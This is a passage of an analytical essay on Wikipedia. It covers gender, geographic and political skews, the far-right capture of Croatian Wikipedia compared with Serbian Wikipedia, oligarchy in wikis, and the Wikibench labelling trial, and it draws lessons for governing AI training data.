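The correction assumes that the traits that made readers reluctant to answer had the same effect on editors, in America and everywhere else, which nobody can test with the data. Russian speakers were 24.3 percent of respondents although the Russian edition had 2.5 percent of Wikipedia's readership, and a model of American readers can't explain that. The correction could even be in the wrong direction. If the women who persisted as editors were unusually committed, they may have answered more readily than male editors, and the raw figure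 would then be too high. Hill and Shaw thought this unlikely to explain their result, partly because the survey also counted people who had stopped editing.

Researchers also can't apply the method to the 14 percent from 2024, because later surveys asked only editors and so have no readers to compare with Pew's. The figures therefore don't establish a rise from 12.7 percent or a fall from 16.1. According to *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), other researchers have since used better samples and got a range of estimates, but none overturned the conclusion that most editors are men.

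### Gaps in coverage

About 20 percent of the biographies on English Wikipedia are of women, up from less than 16 percent a decade earlier. Part of this gap comes from Wikipedia's sources, since historians and newspapers have also written less about women, and Wikipedia's rules require its articles to be based on what others have published. A fairer test of editors' role compares men and women who are about equally eligible for an article. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) describes earlier research of this kind, which found that Wikipedia lacked many biographies of women despite its broad coverage, and that editors might be holding women to a higher standard. It also cautions that the measures used in such studies may miss part of what makes a person notable.

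The best recent study found the opposite pattern in academic biology. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar checked which of the 2,104 women and 3,721 men with tenured or tenure-track biology posts at the leading American research universities had a Wikipedia biography in each year from 2014 to 2024 (summarised in Bayer and Czarking0, *Women in blue?*, 2026). Until 2018 women were significantly less likely than men to have one. The gap reversed in 2022, and by 2024 women were 25 percent more likely to have one. Women with biographies had shorter careers and fewer publications and citations than men with biographies, which suggests that men now needed stronger records to get one.

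The likely cause is an organised effort by volunteers. Women in Red, a project named after the red links that mark missing articles, began in 2015 to write the biographies of women that Wikipedia lacked. Its members created 78 of the 163 biographies of women in the sample that date from 2015 or later. Including a second project, for women scientists, raises the total only to 80, because most of its authors also belonged to Women in Red. The study can't show how many of these women would have got an article anyway.

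Another 2026 study found a similar result in Germany. Lina Spagert, Zeynep İnal and Elke Wolf surveyed 1,839 professors there and found that women's odds of having a biography on German Wikipedia were about 40 percent higher than men's, after accounting for publications, awards and press coverage. The difference appeared only in science and engineering. The study looked at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the pattern is new or whether campaigns produced it.

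The share of women among American editors hardly changed while the gender gap in coverage of biologists closed and then reversed. So a few dozen people with a list of missing articles can close a gap in coverage before the community becomes representative, if somebody cares enough to make the list. But professors are the subject of only a small part of all biographies, and four in five of all biographies are still of men.

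Geographic gaps have proved harder to close. Mark Graham, Bernie Hogan and colleagues (2014), in *Uneven Geographies of User-Generated Information*, mapped the Wikipedia articles that carry coordinates and found few about much of the world. A few conditions, such as population and internet access, explained much of the variation between countries, but some regions had even fewer articles than those conditions would predict. Internet access was therefore necessary but not sufficient, because articles also require people who want to write them and published sources to cite.

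Two newer studies in Bayer and Czarking0's survey of research are relevant to what a model might learn about moral questions and medicine. Guillaume Rollin and José Lages (2025) ranked 237 articles on philosophers in nine language editions, including Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, by how many well-connected pages link to them. The rankings varied a lot between cultures, but Western philosophers were disproportionately prominent. A 2026 study of biomedical articles found that readers concentrate on subjects close to human life, while editors follow their own interests and concentrate their citations on basic science such as molecular biology.

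### Political slant

The most careful test of whether Wikipedia's existing articles lean to one side compares them with an encyclopedia written by experts. In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu (2018) compared nearly 4,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica articles on the same subjects in American politics. They measured slant using phrases that one party's members of Congress use more than the other's. For example, a Republican is more likely to say "death tax" and a Democrat "estate tax". An article's slant is negative if its phrases lean Democratic and positive if they lean Republican, and its bias is the size of the slant regardless of direction.

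Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats than Britannica's and were more biased. But the difference in bias between articles on the same topic was smaller when editors had revised the Wikipedia article more often. Wikipedia's articles are longer, so they contain more of the phrases that signal a political leaning, but the two encyclopedias hardly differed per word.

The evidence that revision removes bias is only correlational, because nobody assigned the revisions at random. Subjects that attract thousands of edits also attract more press coverage and scholarship, and either could make an article more balanced. Greenstein and Zhu's earlier study, *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), followed some 28,000 articles on American politics through Wikipedia's first decade. The average slant began on the Democratic side and moved towards the centre, mainly because editors added articles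 that leaned the other way. Most articles' own slant changed only mildly. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) also associates the decline in slant with new articles that filled gaps. A person can therefore read a slanted article in an encyclopedia that is fairly balanced overall.

David Rozado's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), published by the conservative Manhattan Institute, measured tone instead of vocabulary. Rozado took 1,628 politically loaded terms, mostly names of public figures and institutions, and had a language model label how positively or negatively Wikipedia used each one. On average, right-leaning public figures appeared in more negative contexts than left-leaning ones, a tendency Rozado called mild to moderate. It held for American senators, Supreme Court justices and Western prime ministers, among others,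 but not for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

The main reply to a result like this is that neutral articles need not be equally positive about every subject. Johnson and colleagues, most of whom work for the Wikimedia Foundation, point out that Wikipedia's policy is to summarize reliable sources impartially, and that those sources may be quite positive or quite negative about a subject. A fair article about a politician who went to prison will contain a lot of negative sentences. Rozado's averages can't separate three possible causes: editors who dislike the right, newspapers that cover it more harshly, and politicians who behaved differently.

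This is a good objection to treating the sentiment gap as proof of biased editing. But it doesn't rule out biased editing, because editors also decide which sources are reliable. If they rejected too many conservative outlets, their articles could match the remaining sources perfectly and still lean left. Johnson and colleagues accept that researchers need to distinguish bias in the sources Wikipedia cites from bias in the sources outside it. A decisive study would compare articles with everything their editors could reasonably have cited, including the sources they rejected. Present evidence makes it reasonable to believe that English Wikipedia leans modestly left on American politics, but the cause is much less certain.

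### The same event in different languages

The editors of a language edition can read the same newspapers and often learned the same history at school. Richard Rogers and Emina Sendijarevic's *Neutral or National Point of View?* (2012) compared several editions' articles on the killing of Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The Bosnian title used the word "genocide", the Serbian title "massacre", and the Dutch title "fall". Dutch peacekeepers had been there to protect the town. The articles also differed on the number of victims and who was to blame.

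Aileen Oeberst, Ina von der Beck and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern across dozens of conflicts, so it is not limited to one atrocity. *Collectively Biased Representations of the Past* compares articles about each conflict in the two sides' languages, such as English and Spanish for the Falklands War. Each edition tended to present its own side more favourably. This design is stronger than a study of a single edition because each article serves as a baseline for the other. It can show that the two accounts differ in a self-serving direction, but not which is closer to the truth.

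Many language editions of Wikipedia have an official neutrality policy. Johnson and colleagues found a page corresponding to the English policy in 126 of the more than 300 editions. They note that communities interpret and enforce the policy differently, and that some have far fewer sources in their own language. An editor who follows the policy faithfully but has only one country's press to draw on will summarise that country's view.

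In some editions, volunteers wrote very little of the text. Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has the second-largest Wikipedia, with 6.1 million articles at the start of 2025. According to Seets and colleagues, a program by the linguist Sverker Johansson generates articles for this edition, which has relatively few active users. A developer who measured contribution by number of articles would think that the Cebuano-speaking community had contributed more than the German one.

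### Whether the skews reach language models

Developers train language models on Wikipedia, but its influence depends on how they use it. According to The Signpost (2025), people often overstate its importance in training. English Wikipedia has about 5 billion words, and large models now train on trillions. But developers can repeat a source they trust. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that Wikipedia was about 0.6 percent of the text collected for GPT-3 but 3 percent of the text used in training, because OpenAI repeated it more than three times, a decision in which Wikipedia's editors had no say.

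The most direct evidence on slant again comes from Rozado. For some groups of names, the positive and negative associations in Wikipedia resembled those in an OpenAI model's embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a model represents the meaning of words. Rozado took this as a sign that Wikipedia's biases may be entering AI systems, but the resemblance is only a correlation. The model was also trained on newspapers, books and a very large number of web pages, and Wikipedia's editors base their articles on many of the same newspapers. If the press writes harshly about a senator, both Wikipedia and the model will associate him or her with harsh words, even if the model was never trained on Wikipedia.

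To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare two models that are alike except that one trained without Wikipedia, or with a version whose slant they had altered, and ask both the same political questions. Rozado's comparison didn't do this, and the studies of missing biographies and of language editions measure only the encyclopedia. It is plausible that Wikipedia's skews reach models through training, but these studies don't demonstrate it. A chatbot that looks up an article while answering can pick up skews more directly, because it can repeat the article's wording regardless of what it learned in training.

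### Can a skewed group write balanced text?

Defenders of Wikipedia can accept nearly all of these figures and still deny that they matter much, because they think a text's balance comes from how people write it. An editor who wants to praise a politician has to find a source, and an editor who dislikes the politician will check it. Johnson and colleagues argue that editors, edits and sources may each look biased on their own and yet produce a neutral article together. Which trait is skewed also matters, since a group that is 80 percent male may still contain plenty of people on both sides of a tax dispute.

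In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues inferred editors' politics from whether they worked more on liberal or conservative subjects. Articles edited by a balanced mix of left and right were of higher quality than those edited by politically uniform groups. The effect was strongest in politics but also appeared in social issues and science, and the mixed groups had longer and more substantive debates. *Global Patterns of Knowledge* found that more active editors were more likely to have their edits undone on conspiracy theories and controversies, but less likely on cooking and science, so being active doesn't seem to protect editors from challenge on contested subjects. Neither study assigned editors to articles, however, and an article can be of high quality without being neutral.

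The argument is weakest for Wikipedia's separate language editions. English and Spanish speakers who disagree about the Falklands mostly edit different editions, so the people who would object to a biased sentence rarely see it. Both editions have much the same neutrality rule, yet each favours its own side. Differences in the available sources may explain part of this, but the pattern suggests that a neutrality rule needs editors from opposing sides to enforce it.

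Opponents are also scarce on ordinary articles. Suppose, unrealistically, that editors came to articles at random from a pool in which 14 percent were women. An article with 50 editors would almost certainly have at least one woman, but an article with five would have none 47 percent of the time (0.86^5). Most articles are closer to the second case. German Wikipedia has about half as many volunteers as in 2008 and roughly four times as many articles. In 2025 the newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung checked over 1,000 of its articles at random and found problems in more than a third. At least a fifth of the articles checked contained out-of-date information, and almost as many contained information that had never been correct. If nobody has updated an article's basic facts for years, probably nobody has checked it for balance either.

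Disagreement among editors improves existing articles, but editors can't correct an article that nobody has written. The missing biologists got their biographies because a group set out to write them. A community that governed training data would need both people who disagree working on the same text and someone whose job is to look for what nobody has contributed.

The first remedy works only if contributors can change one another's work. Wikipedia's editors can, but a person who rates two answers about assisted dying usually does it alone, and the next rater doesn't see that choice or have to respond to the reasons for it. If the raters are skewed, as they were in OpenAssistant, an assistant trained on conversations from mostly male volunteers, the combined ratings will be skewed too. A project that is open to volunteers, as Wikipedia is, but collects their judgements separately would therefore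 share Wikipedia's participation problem and lack its best defence, which is that editors can revise one another's work.

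## How Croatian Wikipedia was captured and Serbian Wikipedia was not

Between about 2011 and 2020, a small group of administrators ran the Croatian edition of Wikipedia and used it to promote the views of Croatia's far right. The Croatian and Serbian editions both had the same software and founding principles as English Wikipedia, including neutrality. The Serbian edition is about as old as the Croatian one, serves a closely related language and also attracted nationalists, but no single group took it over.

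### The takeover

Speakers of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian can understand one another, and at first a single Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia served them all. Each language got its own edition in 2002 or 2003. The Croatian edition's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) uses interviews with editors to reconstruct what happened next.

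The new leaders took control of the edition's positions of authority. For a while, one of them was practically the only active "bureaucrat", a volunteer who can appoint administrators. Another coordinated with allies on Discord and Telegram and "installed a bunch of friendly admins", according to a steward, one of the elected volunteers with powers across all editions. This leader also installed two checkusers, who can see accounts' IP addresses and are supposed to catch people using multiple accounts. One of the two later fabricated IP data in an attempt to prove his innocence.

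The group could then use sock puppets to rig administrator elections. In *Croatian Wikipedia*, Smallbones (2021) names the leader as Kubura, an administrator who, according to another editor, had an "army of socks". Administrators also blocked opponents. One cited a rule against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the edition's far-right bias. Others repeatedly deleted a contributor's additions on LGBT subjects over technicalities of language and style.

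The best-known result was the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled a Nazi puppet state in Croatia from 1941 to 1945. Researchers have listed more than 80,000 of its victims by name. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called Jasenovac a "concentration and extermination camp", but from 2017 to 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave known deniers' much lower victim counts the same weight as historians' estimates. Someone could have defended this false balance as neutral, and editors who objected risked a block.

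Editors had complained about the edition since about 2007, and newspapers had reported on it since 2010. Milekić's *Croatian-language Wikipedia* (September 2018) described the edition as an advocate of historical revisionism and "even an inspiration" for it. But Kubura kept editing until November 2020, when volunteers from across the Wikipedias banned him from every edition. The ban was the outcome of a volunteers' request for comment, although The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* attributes it to the Wikimedia Foundation. By the time of the ban, volunteers had also removed many of the other administrators.

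The Foundation's main contribution came afterwards, in June 2021, when it published *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment*, a 61-page report by an anonymous outside expert. The expert described the case as "project capture" and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names and try again. The edition has since improved. One editor said that the new administrators had welcomed an article on Croatia's minority languages that would have been "impossible" under the old ones. But a new administrator reported spending so much time on vandalism that little was left for developing rules, and in October 2022 the edition still had only a proposed policy on blocking.

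### Why Serbian Wikipedia held out

Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022: five who worked mainly on Croatian Wikipedia, four on Serbian Wikipedia, five with roles across editions, and one English Wikipedia editor. The recorded interviews lasted 67 minutes on average. The researchers used a method called grounded theory, in which they labelled the transcripts line by line, grouped the labels into themes and built an explanation from the themes. This method is good for finding an explanation that fits the cases studied, but it doesn't test the explanation on new cases.

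They argue that a community is vulnerable to capture when it is a valuable target, closes its positions of authority to newcomers early on, and relies on personal relationships instead of formal rules.

Value depends on the size of the audience and on whether nationalist stories appeal to it. The monthly averages since 2016 show why the Croatian and Serbian editions were the more attractive targets:

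| Edition | Readers' devices | Active editors |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 4 million | 318 |
| Croatian | 4 million | 181 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 2 million | 40 |
| Bosnian | 1 million | 44 |

The Serbo-Croatian edition also had little national identity to exploit. One interviewee called it a place for "outcasts" from the other three. An edition's value to nationalists can therefore explain why they left two editions alone, but not why, of the other two, they captured only the Croatian one.

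The Croatian and Serbian editions differed in how editors gained authority. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled giving administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and bureaucrat rights to anyone who stayed for two. This brought in many people with different politics before any faction could shut the others out, though a patient group of extremists could have exploited the rule. One editor put the split between liberals and right-wingers at "really like 50-50", and another thought that being "a mixed bunch" had kept conflicts from escalating. On Croatian Wikipedia, editors gained authority through friendship with the leaders. Many who disagreed with the leaders stopped editing, which left fewer people to resist them.

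Serbian Wikipedia also had written rules for removing an administrator who abused the position or lost the community's confidence. Voters in these elections needed an account at least three months old and a minimum number of recent edits, which made the elections harder to win with sock puppets. Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators quoted Jimmy Wales warning against treating them as all-powerful, but in June 2021 it still had no removal procedure.

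Interviewees also mentioned Wikimedia Serbia, a registered non-profit that supports the Wikipedia movement. Such chapters rarely intervene in articles, but they recruit people and attract outside attention, so a takeover is more likely to be noticed.

Kharazian and colleagues use openness and formality to model the risk of capture for valuable communities. The risk is highest when offices are closed and rule is personal, and lowest when offices are open and rules are formal. They place the two mixed combinations in between, but this is conjecture because neither edition is an example of either one. The mixed cases matter to anyone designing a new project, which could easily have open offices and no rules yet, or detailed rules and a closed board.

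Community size is another possible explanation. About 7.3 million people speak Serbian as their first language and 4.9 million speak Croatian, and a larger community has more people to notice abuse. However, the gap in active editors is partly a result of the capture, since the hostile atmosphere drove people away. The Foundation's assessment emphasises the decision to split the editions, which let people sort themselves by political viewpoint and removed those who might have objected. This probably contributed, but the Serbian and Bosnian communities had split off too.

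The interviews are somewhat one-sided. Two former administrators who reportedly played key roles in the capture did not reply to the researchers, and most interviewees already saw capture as a threat. None of the researchers was fluent in the languages, so they interviewed in English and used machine translations of talk pages as a check. The account of the leaders' motives depends on the interviewees' memories, but the changes to the Jasenovac article and the lack of rules can be checked on public pages.

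### How often power concentrates

In 1911 the German sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that as democratic organisations grow, a small group of leaders gains control and starts to pursue its own interests. Shaw and Hill tested this in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), using 683 wikis hosted by Wikia, a company Wales co-founded. The wikis covered subjects such as video games, television shows and the city of Seattle. They were roughly the top one percent of Wikia's sites by number of contributors, and the smallest had 69.

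Shaw and Hill used three weekly measures of oligarchy: whether a wiki appointed a new administrator, how many edits administrators made to the pages about running the wiki, and how many edits by experienced contributors they reverted. Contributors counted as experienced once they had made at least five edits that nobody had reverted and had no more than a quarter of their edits reverted by others, which excluded most vandals and spammers. They used statistical models to compare wikis with different numbers of registered contributors, holding constant each wiki's age, activity and existing number of administrators.

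The coefficient for new administrators was −0.21 on the natural logarithm of the number of contributors, so doubling the contributors lowers the odds of an appointment in a given week by about 14 percent (2^−0.21 ≈ 0.86). The other two effects are much smaller. With coefficients of 0.025 and 0.045, doubling the contributors goes with about 2 percent more administrative edits by administrators (2^0.025 ≈ 1.02) and 3 percent more reverts of experienced contributors (2^0.045 ≈ 1.03). Shaw and Hill attribute increases of 3 and 5 percent to a 1 percent rise in contributors, which is about a hundred times what their coefficients imply. They acknowledge, however, that for a typical wiki these two effects amount to fractions of an edit per week.

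So the study is good evidence that administrator positions tend to close to newcomers as wikis grow, but weak evidence that administrators turn against their members. On Seattle Wiki, for example, the number of contributors kept rising until 2010, but nobody became an administrator after late 2005. This concentrated power but wasn't capture, since the same few people can run a city guide well for years. For the Croatian case, the finding means that closed administrator positions are common, and that the founders of Serbian Wikipedia had to work against the usual tendency.

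Nobody knows how common capture is. Kharazian and colleagues mention reports of similar governance on the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi Wikipedias. In 2021 the Foundation banned several administrators of the Chinese edition over "infiltration concerns", and reporters alleged that they had promoted a pro-Beijing viewpoint. With Croatian, that makes six of more than 300 editions, but that count includes only cases that outsiders learned about.

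*Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (Konieczny 2009), an earlier study of English Wikipedia, reached a more optimistic conclusion than Shaw and Hill. It followed every change to the verifiability policy from August 2003 to the end of 2006. If an oligarchy ruled Wikipedia, the same people should have kept winning disputes over such a central rule. Only 81 editors made the important changes or took part in the important disputes, and 33 of them were or later became administrators. But administrators' contested changes to the policy's content survived only 18 percent of the time, against 13 percent for other editors. Administrators did have fewer of their edits challenged, 41 percent compared with 67 percent for other editors, and their contested reverts survived more often. Being an administrator had no statistically significant relationship with winning disputes, though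 with 81 editors the test could have missed a moderate one.

Konieczny, who was an administrator himself, identified several forces that slow oligarchy. Editors debate policy on public pages that remain available to read later. The number of administrators is unlimited, and most of them keep writing articles. Dissatisfied editors can copy the whole encyclopedia to start a rival, so leaders have to keep them reasonably content.

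The main forces Konieczny describes failed on Croatian Wikipedia. Its leaders decided matters in private chats and presented the result as a consensus. There was no limit on the number of administrators, but one bureaucrat could control who became one. Some dissenters moved to the rival Serbo-Croatian edition, but most readers didn't follow, because search engines favoured the national editions and many Croatians had never heard of the alternative. Konieczny's forces are real, but they work only if nobody controls both appointments and blocks.

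The two studies also cover different places and periods, since one looks at a very large encyclopedia in its first years and the other at hundreds of much smaller wikis. Heaberlin and DeDeo's history of Wikipedia's norms doesn't settle the matter, because they wrote, in a passage that RealKM (2016) reprinted, that their findings were consistent with the iron law but also complemented accounts of Wikipedia's power becoming less centralised.

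### The missing principles and the layer above

Several of Ostrom's principles were missing on Croatian Wikipedia. Ordinary editors had no effective say in the rules, and the checkusers who should have monitored the administrators owed their positions to those same administrators. Sanctions were not graduated, since administrators could block critics without any written policy. Editors also had no fair way to resolve conflicts, because the administrators who heard a complaint were often the people it concerned. Serbian Wikipedia was open to pseudonymous strangers too, but its voting rules limited who could take part in elections, where a boundary mattered most.

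Outsiders fully recognised the editions' right to organise, and this made matters worse. The freedom to govern themselves protects honest communities from interference, but for years it also protected the group that had taken over Croatian Wikipedia.

Nested organisation is supposed to correct this. Wikipedia's layer above the local communities consists of a few shared principles, the stewards and the Foundation, and Kharazian and colleagues call it "incredibly thin". The Wikipedias share a name and a reputation, but no body like the Philippine irrigation societies' joint meeting regularly checked whether each edition still followed the common principles. Editors opened at least three global requests for comment about Croatian Wikipedia, but the assessment found an "evident failure" of that system to solve the problem, and no adequate alternative. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust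 and safety, admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks".

The upper layer eventually banned Kubura through a global discussion, but only some 13 years after the first complaints. Valencia's water court meets every week, and by comparison this response was so slow that it hardly counts as nested government.

A stronger upper layer would also be dangerous, because its members couldn't read most of the languages they supervised and whoever captured it would have power over every edition. The assessment made a narrower recommendation to choose administrators jointly with the other Serbo-Croatian communities and consider reuniting the editions. This seems better, because the outsiders would understand the articles and include people with opposing views of the same history. The Signpost reported that the Foundation has also built a "Knowledge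 Integrity Risk Observatory" to help communities monitor editions at risk. It may give earlier warning, but somebody would still have to act on it.

### Capture of a model's training data

A group that captured a community's training data could skew it without adding anything false. Suppose that 100 volunteers rate a model's answers about assisted dying, and that they split 60/30/10 like the country in the earlier example. The people in charge then find technical reasons to block 20 of the 30 who think it is always wrong. The remaining 80 volunteers split 75/12.5/12.5 percent. If the project requires the model to present every view with at least 15 percent support, the model would present two views before the blocks and only one afterwards. Every remaining rating is somebody's honest opinion, so an inspector who checked the ratings one by one would find nothing wrong.

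The change to the Jasenovac article was much easier to see than a change in a trained model would be. Anyone who read both languages could compare the Croatian article with the German one, and the page history recorded who had written what. A trained model has no such history. The ratings become small adjustments to a vast set of numbers, mixed with the effects of all its other training, so outsiders would have to infer the change from the model's answers to many questions. Correcting a model also takes longer than reverting an article, which an editor can do in seconds, because a developer has to train the model again. Copies that people have already downloaded stay as they were.

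The most useful records would therefore cover what the community left out. The project could record every rejected contribution and every block, with the rule cited and the name of the official responsible. In the example, an auditor could then see that the project had excluded two thirds of one side and none of the others. That wouldn't prove bad faith, since one side might have broken more rules, but the auditor would know which blocks to examine. The developer could also train a second model with the excluded ratings restored and measure how much the answers changed. This would require the project to keep each dated version of the rating instructions and the exact dataset behind every released model.

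Appointments need records too, because the Croatian group took over the administrative positions before it changed the Jasenovac article. Years before newspapers wrote about the camp, a public list of who appointed whom and who voted could have shown that one bureaucrat controlled nearly all promotions.

Detailed records are not enough. "Every single action that anybody ever did has been tagged to the second," Simon DeDeo said of Wikipedia in Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Is Basically a Corporate Bureaucracy*. Croatian Wikipedia ran on the same software, but its capture still lasted about nine years. The leaders made their decisions in chats that the software didn't record, and a checkuser fabricated some of the technical evidence. A project that governs training data should therefore keep a copy of its logs with an organisation that its officers can't control, and give that organisation a deadline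 for answering complaints.

Full publication would put contributors at risk, since a person's ratings on assisted dying may reveal their religion or their experience of illness. The expert who wrote the Croatian assessment stayed anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment. A project could publish ratings under pseudonyms and let only outside auditors see who gave them. The auditors would then have much the same power as the checkusers, so the community would need a way to remove them.

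## Wikibench, where Wikipedia editors labelled data for AI

Wikipedia editors can debate an article on its talk page and rewrite one another's sentences, but for years they had no similar way to dispute the data behind Wikipedia's own AI tools. In 2023, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University tested a system for doing this, Wikibench, on English Wikipedia for a week. Contributors chose the items, labelled them, settled disputes and rewrote some of the rules. This is close to community-governed data, although the labels were about vandalism, not ethics.

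### Labels from editors working alone

Volunteers known as patrollers watch new edits and revert the harmful ones. ORES, a service that hosts AI models for Wikipedia, estimates how likely each edit is to be damaging, so patrollers can check the most suspicious ones first. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that checking all 290,000 daily edits across the language editions would take 483 hours a day, or about six seconds per edit, and that ORES reduces this by 90 percent.

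ORES learned to identify damaging edits from labels that editors gave on a separate website called Wikilabels. Volunteers supplied the training data but governed very little of it. Engineers selected the edits, and the site assigned each one to a single editor, who could not see other people's labels or discuss hard cases. If an edit went to someone with strict views on style, the model was trained on that strict judgment.

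Before designing Wikibench, the team consulted eight Wikipedians who had used, built or labelled data for such tools. These editors thought Wikilabels had failed to catch on partly because it took patrollers away from Wikipedia to judge edits a second time. One compared capturing judgements during normal work to "sticking a waterwheel in a river".

### From one editor's label to the group's

Wikibench therefore adds a small form to the page where patrollers already compare an edit with the previous version. A patroller who chooses to label an edit records whether it damages the article and whether its author acted in good faith. These are separate questions because a newcomer can damage an article while trying to improve it. The patroller can also mark an answer as low-confidence and add a note.

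Nobody else can change this individual label. If the edit is new to the dataset, the label also becomes the edit's primary label, which is meant to express the group's view. Each edit has a page listing everyone's individual labels and notes, with a talk page attached. When a later patroller's label differs from the primary one, Wikibench shows a message suggesting a discussion. Anyone can change the primary label, and Wikibench then notifies the people who labelled the edit earlier. It never sets the primary label by counting votes, in keeping with Wikipedia's rules on consensus. The individual labels stay on the page, so a reader can see, for example, that two of six patrollers disagreed, and why.

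A public table of all the edits helps people find the contested ones. Wikibench counts each "damaging" label as 1 and each "not damaging" label as −1, halves the number if the patroller was unsure, and ranks each edit by the standard deviation of its numbers. An edit scores 1 if six confident patrollers split evenly, 0.5 if six unsure ones split evenly, and 0 if six confident ones agree.

### A dispute about too many links

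One edit in the trial added links to an article that already had too many. Two patrollers gave it opposite labels for damage, and four more found it through the table. One of them wrote that "overlinking is damaging for legibility", especially in a section that was already 80 percent links. Another agreed that there were too many links but didn't think they really damaged the article. The discussion on the edit's talk page showed that people were using "damaging" differently, so the second patroller took the question to the talk page for the whole project.

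The team's original definition was circular, since it said only that the label indicated whether an edit caused damage. The participants replaced it with one that counted an edit as constructive if it improved the article, regardless of what else its author could have improved. An edit that made no difference was not damaging, but a neatly formatted falsehood was. Under this definition, the dispute about links comes down to whether the edit made the section harder to read, which still takes judgement but is a much narrower question.

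Skipping this kind of discussion can cause problems. *Computer-Aided Tagging on Wikimedia Commons* (2026) examines an AI tool that suggested tags on Wikipedia's sister site for images and other media. It finds that such tools can disrupt volunteers' work when the community hasn't agreed on what the task is.

The participants discovered that administrators had since hidden some of the labelled edits from public view. One person wondered about labelling these as damaging, but the group removed them after others argued that people should be able to inspect everything in the dataset. The participants also noticed that the dataset had a far higher proportion of damaging edits than Wikipedia as a whole, as one would expect from people who go looking for vandalism. They added a statement that the data was not a representative sample and that any use on Wikipedia outside the project would need a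 strong consensus first. The data is public, and nothing enforced the requirement for consensus.

### What twelve editors produced

The trial had 12 participants in nine countries, who had each made between about 900 and 48,000 edits. The team offered them $150 and asked for at least ten labels and three discussions a day on five days. All gave more than the required 50 labels and half gave more than 150, so together they gave more than 1,200 labels, covering 757 edits. Of these edits, 61 percent had the primary label "damaging" and 48 percent had the primary label "bad-faith".

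Much of the dataset was less collaborative than the design intended. Only 57 percent of the edits received labels from at least two people, though this rose to 79 percent for edits added while all 12 participants were active. The other 43 percent of the dataset had one labeller per edit, as on Wikilabels, but other people could see and challenge the label. Kuo and colleagues didn't report how often a primary label went against the majority of individual labels, so it is unclear how often discussion led to a different result from a simple vote.

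The Wikibench team tested whether its labels were better than those of editors working alone. Participants labelled 90 edits that Wikilabels had already covered. The team had picked two thirds of these because they looked ambiguous or contested. The two systems' labels differed on 33 edits. Five other Wikipedians then labelled those 33 through ordinary discussion, without knowing the earlier labels, and their consensus tended to match Wikibench's. Each label has only two possible values, so their consensus had to match one system or the other, and chance alone would have produced a roughly even split. But the test was small, and the five Wikipedians had already shown interest in joining the trial.

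Discussion sometimes helped by supplying a missing fact. A participant in Italy saw nothing wrong with adding a picture to an article about a Southeast Asian coffee, until a participant in Singapore pointed out that it showed a company logo and violated copyright. Discussion can also lead people to defer to others. One participant worried that if the "big guys" labelled an edit one way, "maybe the small guys will follow". Patrollers who labelled from an edit's own page could see everyone else's answers first, so some of the agreement may not have been independent.

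### Using the labels to judge two models

Kuo and colleagues used the primary labels to compare ORES with Revert-Risk, a model that the Wikimedia Foundation had developed to replace it. Revert-Risk was trained on records of which edits people had reverted, so its developers didn't need to ask anyone for labels. Kuo and colleagues measured each model's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen damaging edit a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would get 0.5. ORES got 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79, but Revert-Risk's developers had found it better than ORES when they tested both against reverts.

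By a standard approximation, the sampling error of each score is about 0.015 for a dataset of this size, so the gap is probably not due to chance. However, ORES may have had an advantage because it had trained on editors' answers to the same two questions. The individual mistakes are more telling, because they show that a record of what people did can be a poor guide to what they think people should have done. In one case, a vandal kept reverting an editor who was removing vandalism. Revert-Risk correctly flagged the editor's repair as likely to be reverted, but the participants and ORES rated it harmless.

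The comparison did not use the disagreement that Wikibench had preserved. Patrollers confidently agreed on most edits. When they disagreed and were unsure, the edit was probably ambiguous, but when they disagreed confidently, they probably had different standards. For example, some called an edit that split a link damaging because it broke the style guide, while others said it read better and that the guide wasn't mandatory. A test that used every label could reward a model for reflecting such disagreement. Under this form of distributional pluralism, if four of six patrollers called an edit damaging, the best estimate might be a probability of two thirds.

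Neither model was trained on Wikibench's labels. The participants produced a standard for judging AI tools, which the Foundation was free to ignore. Their role in setting it was still unusual. *CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well models fit the norms of Reddit communities, by contrast used three recruited annotators, who were told to judge each answer solely by a written profile of the community.

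### If the label were "morally acceptable"

If the 12 participants had instead labelled a model's answers about assisted dying as morally acceptable or unacceptable, the software would have worked much as before, but the new definition of damage would have had no obvious counterpart. Asking whether an article got better works when everyone wants a good encyclopedia and has learned from the same policies what one looks like. People who think assisted dying is always wrong and people who would allow it share no similar idea of what makes an answer better.

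The default would become controversial too. Treating an edit as harmless when nobody can show that it made the article worse carries little risk, since someone can revert it later. But treating a model's answer as acceptable until someone proves it harmful favours the permissive side, and the opposite rule favours the restrictive side.

The primary label would be the biggest problem. One participant said disputes mostly ended with someone conceding that the other person had "the better argument". Such concessions are much less likely on assisted dying. If the 12 split seven to four to one, like the country in the earlier example, and nobody changes their mind, the primary label will depend on who is most willing to keep editing it. A model trained only on primary labels would then learn one side's view. For a moral question, the individual labels would be the most important part of the dataset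 to keep.

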